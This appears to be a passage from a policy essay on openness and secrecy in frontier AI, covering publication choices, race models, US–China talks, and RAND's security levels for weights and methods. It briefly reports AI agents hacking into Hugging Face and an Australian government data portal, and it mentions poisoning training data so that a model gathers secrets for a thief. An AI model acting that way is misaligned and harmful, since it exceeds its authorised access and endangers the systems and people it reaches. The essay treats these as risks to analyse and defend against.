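The low-risk finding for automated vulnerability detection dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to the strongest models of 2026. It rested on the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged. An OpenAI model has since hacked Hugging Face. Because that model was closed, the incident doesn't measure how much risk an open release would add, but it makes it hard to treat the latest models as similar to earlier tools. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a model gains new tools or becomes better at acting on its own. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones.

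Filtering may help less in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to break in. But defenders can run an open model on their own systems without showing their code to another company, which helps during an attack. Staged release and the delay of some months before open models match closed ones can both give defenders a head start. That helps organisations that repair their software quickly, but not a hospital running an old system that nobody updates, because attackers can keep their copy of the model indefinitely.

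## The case for deciding by kind of information and by audience

People who want to guard frontier AI mostly want to protect weights and training methods, while those who want openness worry mostly about flaws that outsiders have no chance to find. A company could meet many of both sides' concerns by publishing what makes AI safer, withholding what makes it more powerful or easier to misuse, and showing some things only to people it has vetted.

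### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as a set of separate choices. A developer can be open or closed about its scientific ideas, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities (what its systems can do), and goals.

Bostrom expected more openness to do good in the short run. Most leading developers already published much of their research, so publishing the rest would spread existing techniques a little faster. The effect on new research was harder to predict. Firms may invest less if they can't profit from exclusive ideas, but researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and open laboratories waste less effort repeating each other's work. He guessed that one developer choosing to be more open would speed up progress, but he could not tell whether a rule forcing openness on everyone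 would do the same.

His long-term worry was about races to build superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. As in Aschenbrenner's argument about countries, a leader with a small margin may then lose it by stopping to build and test its controls. It may also lose its lead by adopting a safety measure that makes its system much slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

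Openness also affects who wins the race, as a simple model in Bostrom's notes illustrates. Suppose building the system takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If each team has to find every idea itself, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. With *ry* = 0.1, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if the system takes one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it takes three.

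Secrecy favours large organisations, because a small team has a much better chance when everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing. Openness therefore lowers the risk of a monopoly but raises the risk that a reckless amateur succeeds. But if chips are scarcer than ideas, openness favours whoever owns the most chips.

Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. A developer that overestimates its system's abilities finds out when the system fails at a task, but one that overestimates the system's safety may get no warning before an accident. Outsiders can correct this optimism. They may also devote a larger share of their effort to safety than the developer would, because everyone benefits from safety and outsiders gain less from making the product more powerful.

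He thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects. Governments could prepare better if they knew what was coming, but a developer that learned it was only slightly behind might cut corners to catch up.

These judgements depend partly on values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a riskier race to get medical benefits sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding extinction.

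They also depend on timing. Bostrom noted that ideas published long before the final stage of a race would have spread by then anyway, so a developer could start open and close later. But then its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the eventual benefits. OpenAI's shift from the openness it promised at its founding to the secrecy of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows how easily a company can switch.

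### Choosing the audience

Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) distinguishes strategic information (goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards) from technical information (papers, data and code). Krakovna thought a developer could safely share more of its strategic information, and that papers were less dangerous than code because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper. She also suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective while withholding the code that pursues it. A company today could publish the principles it trains a model to follow and keep the training code private. Outsiders could then criticise the principles, though they would still need to test whether the model follows them.

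*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) added the choice of audience. A company can give information to everyone, to applicants it has screened, to safety researchers, or to a few named individuals. Since a company can publish information later but can't undo publication, it has a reason to start with a small audience when the consequences are very uncertain.

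None of these writers gives a complete schedule of what to disclose, but their principles imply something like this:

| | Competitors | Rival states | The public and its regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Only weights that are safe enough for anyone to download | Only weights that are safe enough for anyone to download | Public: downloads of the safer models. Regulators and vetted researchers: supervised study of the others |
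| **Algorithmic insights** | Safety methods, but not ways to build stronger or cheaper models | Published safety methods | Public: safety methods. Regulators: confidential briefings on other methods when a safety check requires them |
| **Model outputs** | Ordinary use, with limits on large-scale copying | Ordinary use at most, with dangerous requests blocked | Public: ordinary use. Vetted testers: the model's full reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards |
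| **Findings about dangers and flaws** | Private warnings about flaws their own models may share | Published findings, without working attacks | Public: general findings. Regulators and people who can fix the flaw: the details |
| **The company's own conduct** | Published accident reports and safety plans | Published accident reports and safety plans | Public: accident reports and safety plans. Regulators: security details in confidence |

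Rival states can read whatever a company publishes, so for each piece of information the company has to choose whether to tell everyone, selected people, or nobody. Telling selected people works only if they keep the secret, and each person added makes a leak more likely. How much detail a company should share about a flaw also depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, a question Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe have studied.

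### Secrecy by default

Anthropic has followed part of this approach. According to Wasil and colleagues, it wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Amodei has said that the company publishes its interpretability work, so its stated policy roughly matches the table. Withholding research keeps useful methods from competitors, but it also gives up a way to attract investors and talented researchers, which publishing can do.

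The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, went much further and withheld most of its safety research. Its *2018 Update* (November 2018) announced that MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous work.

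MIRI was working on basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and it could not predict where the answers would lead. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which shows how large an error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so a safety idea like that would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of safe AI might likewise help people build more powerful AI, and MIRI thought it could take five or ten years to find out, so it favoured long delays before publication.

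MIRI also said that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to decide whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to colleagues. The evidence was the researchers' own reports. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including harder recruitment and fundraising and less feedback from outside scientists.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that its main non-public project had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to make safe than current machine learning. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did not know whether it failed because of the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's governance team, lists about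 400 research questions for anyone to work on.

Secrecy made the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out. A published account of a dead end could have saved other researchers from repeating it. The failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake, though, because ambitious basic research often fails when it is done openly too.

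An organisation that keeps its findings secret can still publish its rules for deciding what to keep secret. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on information that could cause harm if it spread, so that outsiders could hold it to account. They would still have trouble checking whether it followed the policy.

### Structured access and tiered release

A company can also keep a model's weights to itself while letting chosen people use or study the model under certain conditions, which is called structured access. It might offer the public a chatbot that refuses questions about dangerous pathogens, and give a vetted biosecurity team a version that answers them so the team can measure the danger. A few other researchers might study the model's internal calculations on the company's computers. If any of them misuse their access, the company can end it.

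The company can also deny or revoke access for a researcher who embarrasses it. Structured access is therefore a better substitute for open weights when someone other than the company chooses the researchers.

Tiered release applies similar reasoning to the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would allow a developer to release an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that it can control the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Kapoor and colleagues asked people who warn of a danger to show that a release would add to it. Özcan and colleagues also object to treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others.

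Once a model's weights are public, its developer has little control over who uses it. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that China's military used them anyway. They also found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The 2026 proposals described earlier try to supply one. Tse and colleagues would have developers sort their own models into zones, while Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent body.

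Without a shared standard, the least cautious developer decides for everyone, a problem that Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 developers independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. One company's caution therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

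### When a safety method makes a better product

This approach assumes that someone can tell safety research from research that makes AI more powerful, but one piece of work often does both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. In one experiment, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and chose the better attempt at a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the figure learned to do one.

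Developers later applied the method to chatbots in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). A one-point advantage gives 73%.
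3. The developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

RLHF made models better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and much more pleasant to use. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. According to Wasil and colleagues, ChatGPT's release appears to have increased the hype around AI and sped up its development.

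A reviewer applying the table in 2017 would have classed RLHF as a safety method and approved its publication. Five years later, RLHF helped to intensify the kind of race that Bostrom feared. Other safety methods could have similar effects, because much safety research aims to make AI do what people want, and customers will pay more for AI that does. A company can also abuse this overlap by calling a capability paper safety research in order to publish it for prestige, or by calling an embarrassing safety result a capability secret in order to hide it. Bostrom warned that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. A company's own classification deserves little trust without some outside check, such as a confidential audit.

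Defenders of the middle position can reply that many cases, such as a report of a failed safeguard or a trick that halves the cost of training, are easier to classify than RLHF. For work that falls in between, they can compare how much publication would help safety with how much it would speed up capabilities, allowing for what others would soon discover anyway.

By that test, publishing RLHF is defensible. OpenAI built GPT-3 without it, so keeping it secret would not have prevented powerful language models, but would have left other developers with models that were harder to steer. Companies adopted RLHF because it improved their products, so it avoided the conflict that worried Bostrom, in which a safety measure makes a system less useful and careful developers fall behind. But the commercial success of chatbots drew in money and competitors, which may have left less time to solve harder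 safety problems, though nobody can measure how history would have gone without RLHF.

Wasil and colleagues propose a procedure for such cases. A board drawn from a company's safety and security teams would review research before publication, using a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. The company would store dated records of withheld findings in a private repository, so it could share them later with someone who had a good reason to see them. The review would catch some dangerous papers, but probably not one like the RLHF paper, whose commercial importance took five years to become obvious.

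The kind of long delay MIRI favoured would have allowed for that uncertainty, but MIRI acknowledged that delay gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. If OpenAI and DeepMind had kept RLHF secret for five years, outside researchers would have started studying its weaknesses only in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Sharing it privately with other safety researchers would have reduced that loss but would hardly have kept the method from competitors. In 2018 MIRI counted only three dedicated AI safety teams besides its own, and two of them were inside OpenAI and DeepMind.

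## The case against treating rival states as enemies

A company that decides what to share based on who will receive it still treats rival states mainly as thieves. Some researchers think this attitude is dangerous in itself. They argue that when governments and companies describe AI as a contest with an enemy, both sides hurry, stop discussing the dangers they share, and drive away researchers from the other country. People who hold this view can still want companies to secure their model weights, but they object to making victory over one country the purpose of AI policy.

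### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of an AI race and of talking about one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They accepted that the talk was partly accurate, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

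Talking about AI development as a race can start one that neither side wants. Two governments might each prefer to develop AI carefully if the other did the same. But if the first keeps announcing that it has to win, the second might expect it to hurry and speed up its own work. The first government could then cite the speed-up as proof that it was right about the race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's most comprehensive national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading the technology through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only as something to explore. The Chinese government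 has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led push for AGI would require.

The lack of centralised computing is better evidence than the wording of the plans, because a government can leave its real aims out of a published document but would struggle to hide huge data centres. Still, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. Beijing could also change its policy, perhaps in response to what Washington does.

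American companies have used fear of China to ask for money and lighter rules. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". A company can therefore cite competition with China to justify avoiding safety tests as well as hiding its methods.

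The harm to cooperation is harder to measure. In the summer of 2025, the American government published an AI Action Plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, since officials who want to slow down look naive when the other side has promised to win.

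The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest only one country can win could make conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Graylin makes a milder version of the argument in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could do more harm than the threat itself.

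### How hostility affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

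A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's level of safety follows from what the runner-up would do:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
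2. By overtaking, the runner-up can therefore expect a value of about *s* − *d*.
3. By letting the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that outcome is worth to the runner-up.
4. Overtaking pays only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
5. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *d*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*.

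With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. Either doubling the enmity to 0.8 or halving the lead to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.25. If the enmity falls to 0.2 or the lead grows to 0.4, the leader can be completely safe.

The model therefore supports both Aschenbrenner's advice to protect a lead and his critics' advice to reduce hostility. It also shows that added hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Suppose tighter security increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the accusations that come with it raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6. The leader's safety stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.75 instead, safety falls to 0.4, and the effort to extend the lead has made the world more dangerous.

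Efforts to build trust can shrink the leader's lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But if sharing discoveries halves both the enmity and the lead, it achieves nothing. Sharing safety research is better, provided it doesn't help the runner-up catch up.

In the fourth step, only the runner-up's enmity matters. If the United States is ahead, it gains little in the model by thinking better of China unless China also becomes less afraid of an American victory. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI, which Aschenbrenner recommends, could reduce that fear, but a plan for global dominance would increase it.

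### What the teams know about each other

One of the model's results favours secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
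| **High enmity (1), capabilities between 0 and 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Low enmity (0.2), capabilities between 0 and 0.2** | 50% | 89% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because no team then knows that it is behind and needs to take risks. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. Publishing capabilities usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when enmity is low and all the teams are weak. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions heavily, but it doesn't need to if it can see that it has a safe lead.

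This result gives companies a reason not to advertise how close they are to a competitor. Because it concerns capabilities, it does not justify hiding a failed safeguard. A company also cannot remain completely ignorant of its own models' capabilities, because it has to test the models to sell them safely. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, making agreements harder to reach.

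The model has serious limits. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so the formula can't be used to calculate how safe either would be. The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity and race only once, and it leaves out theft and treaties. It also assumes that everyone takes the danger seriously, but a runner-up that didn't believe the disaster could happen would race even if it only slightly disliked losing.

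### Suspected spies and their colleagues

Some people who have worked at AI companies also fear foreign spies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of pursuing superintelligence irresponsibly. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reported in October that he had said in a podcast interview that he was "90%" sure China had spies inside both.

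Coxon offered no evidence for his warning that China has placed spies in two large American AI companies, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon had worked at both companies, so his suspicion deserves some attention, but he trained models and admitted that he was not an expert in security procedures. He also said that colleagues sometimes discussed the subject as a joke. An independent investigation would provide much better evidence than his estimate.

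Even if he is right, a strong suspicion about a company justifies only a very weak one about any one employee. In a company of 1,000 people, if each independently had a 1 in 435 chance of being a spy, there would be a 90% chance of at least one spy. Coxon seems to understand this. According to Infobae, he named no suspects, objected to stereotyping Chinese people and said he didn't want a witch-hunt.

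He did want companies to vet their staff more thoroughly, and he expected a ban on Chinese nationals, which he thought would be a little sad because they were his friends. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he also favoured hiring rules that might resemble the aerospace industry's. Such restrictions were realistic, since a government order in June 2026 had already covered foreign employees.

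A ban on Chinese citizens could remove many of the people that American AI companies depend on, though it would spare researchers from China who have become Americans. Antena 3 cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37% were American. Three years earlier the shares were 27% and 31%.

Suppose 380 of an AI company's 1,000 employees are Chinese nationals, and three of those 380 are spies. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove the three spies and 377 innocent people. Individual checks that wrongly excluded 5% of the innocent would remove about 19 of them, though a trained spy might pass. The ban would also miss an American whom a foreign agency had bribed or blackmailed.

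Some of the excluded researchers would probably take jobs in China, bringing the knowledge the ban was supposed to protect. Those who stayed in American companies under suspicion might avoid telling security staff about an approach from Chinese intelligence, because reporting it could end their careers. Companies can avoid much of this harm by giving access to the weights only to people who need it, whatever their nationality, which also protects against insiders from other countries.

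Coxon argued that because China could steal American advances at any time, an American lead wouldn't last, and slowing down American companies would also slow China. He wanted an international agreement on how AI companies should divide their resources between safety research and making AI smarter. In the racing model, easy theft keeps the lead small however fast the leader works. The leader could then take the time to be careful only if it stopped the theft or reduced its rival's hostility.

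### The talks of 2026

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a first step towards cooperation in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

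The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes how an incident channel between the US and China could help. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents got into important Chinese systems the same way, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher the article cites, said it was unclear how either government would reassure the other.

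The channel would help only if a company quickly told its own government about the accident and the governments agreed on what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model. This matters because the victim might be reporting the theft to the state responsible for it.

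Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, the most concrete result reported from the meeting (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua was less specific, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

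China's official summary also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Press accounts of the summit didn't describe a separate session of the new dialogue or say that the incident channel was working. The same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. By one side's account, the November exchange produced a promise about military AI, but few details about anything else are public.

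In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The Singapore Consensus argues that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

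The research priorities in the Consensus include work that rivals could share, such as filters that keep weapons knowledge out of training data, tests of what an open model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and joint reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. China gains little military advantage from learning how an American company filters out instructions for making a virus, and Americans are safer if Chinese open-weight models use similar filters. But the Consensus doesn't commit any company or government to share its results.

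### Cooperation without trust

People who put security first reply that a friendly agreement is worth little if nobody can check whether it is being kept. A state that promises to slow down and then continues in secret gains the lead its partner gave up. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a group of experts argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

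The promise about military AI would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but can't easily tell whether a person considered an AI's recommendation or approved it automatically within seconds. A limit on training would be somewhat easier to check because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections. But inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the secrets of the models on them.

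Rivals also continue to spy on each other while they negotiate. In the weeks before the Shenzhen summit, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip company Nvidia over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the leaders hadn't discussed the case. He also argued that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met.

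These are good reasons to keep protecting weights during talks, but they don't make talks pointless. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while spying on each other. Some kinds of cooperation also need little trust. If an American laboratory publishes a test for dangerous biological knowledge, Chinese researchers can run it themselves to see whether it works. The laboratory doesn't have to know what they do with the test, as long as the test doesn't teach anyone how to make a weapon.

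Incident warnings between rival states require trust, because a government could describe a deliberate attack by an AI agent as an accident. To convince the other state, it might have to hand over records of the agent's actions and instructions. Those records could also reveal how the model works and which of the company's defences failed.

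## Can a company keep a model or a method from a state?

Rival states keep spying while they negotiate, so a company's ability to keep them out matters a great deal. Two detailed RAND studies, one on model weights and one on algorithmic insights, suggest that a company can make theft slow and expensive but can't yet stop a state that makes it a top priority. Methods are harder to protect than weights, because people have to know a method to use it.

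### Five attackers and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation and describes the protection needed against each grade. Its security levels (SLs) are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker | What protecting the weights requires |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
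| **SL2** | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a company insider | Tight limits on who can use the weights, software that makes copying them hard, monitoring for insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| **SL4** | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
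| **SL5** | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion, a state's help and methods far ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer of security, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 25%, through four about 6%, and through eight about 0.4%. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one corrupt administrator might hold the keys to several.

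RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running malicious code, misusing passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are eavesdropping on data or networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, recruiting or blackmailing staff, and attacks specific to AI. A company has to defend against all nine, because even excellent network security doesn't protect against an engineer who has been bribed.

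More than 30 experts, including government specialists and senior security staff from frontier AI companies, helped RAND estimate how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker. Eight of the attacks looked infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

These estimates describe a single operation, but states run many. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites. If a state made ten independent attempts to steal from the same company, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

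The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is that customers use a model over the internet, and RAND did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with existing products.

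RAND mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government's intelligence services operate freely against domestic firms. Chinese developers, for instance, probably can't keep much from their government.

Measuring attackers in people and dollars may also become misleading as AI improves. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources. If AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, a lone criminal could mount the kind of attack that SL3 is meant to stop.

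### Why methods leak more easily

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to methods. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. It lists 44 attacks, 38 of them taken from the study of weights.

One of the six new attacks is to poison training data so that a model collects secrets for the thief. The rest target people and workplaces:

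- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

A company can keep weights on guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine a method this way because the method exists in code, design documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. Researchers work at home and travel to conferences. Many value openness, so a spy's technical question can pass for ordinary professional interest.

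Participants in the study said that the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They considered human spying and careless talk the most serious threat. They also thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords or a talkative former employee. A newer risk is that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an engineer a method from a project he has no permission to see.

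The study relies on expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They marked which attacks each type of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers converted the answers into five-point scores and looked for cases where the attackers seemed stronger than the defences. They also interviewed eight experts individually and asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

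Most participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets leak than how much a restriction would slow research. The study also did not test any of the five levels at a working laboratory.

### Compartmentalization

The experts strongly agreed that protecting methods depends on compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their job requires. Suppose 500 employees know a method, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. If only 20 people know it, the chance falls to about 2%. A smaller group also means fewer laptops to protect and fewer people for a foreign agency to approach.

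Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would make the divisions stricter at each level. Their lists come on top of the measures for weights:

| Level | Main additions for protecting methods |
|---|---|
| **ISL1** | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders |
| **ISL2** | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff, protection for whistleblowers |
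| **ISL3** | Named compartments with lists of authorised people, a ban on personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| **ISL4** | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, reports on personal relationships, reviews of publications and social media |
| **ISL5** | No staff who work across the top compartments, no remote work on protected methods, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

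A company can divide a large project so that no one person knows all of it. One team might know how to select the training data and another how to arrange the chips. But an idea that fits in one sentence can't be divided, so the company can only limit how many people hear it, and everyone who builds the model may need to know it.

### A file and a sentence

A cap of one megabit a second on outbound data would stretch the theft of Muse Spark 1.2's weights to about 75 days, but it would delay a 200-character sentence describing a method by less than two thousandths of a second. The company can also count copies of a file and log who opens it, but it can't check what a departing engineer remembers.

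A thief who steals only a method still needs chips, data and good engineers to use it, though a gang without them could sell the method to a state that has them. But a method can improve several generations of models, while a stolen model starts to go out of date. A thief who steals a model's weights may also learn some of the methods used to make it.

Some methods become visible once a company sells a product that uses them. For example, outsiders could see that models which reason before answering did better, and competitors could try to build their own. Secrecy can at most delay the spread of ideas like this. If competitors would work out a method within six months anyway, a leak in the fifth month shortens the company's lead by about one month.

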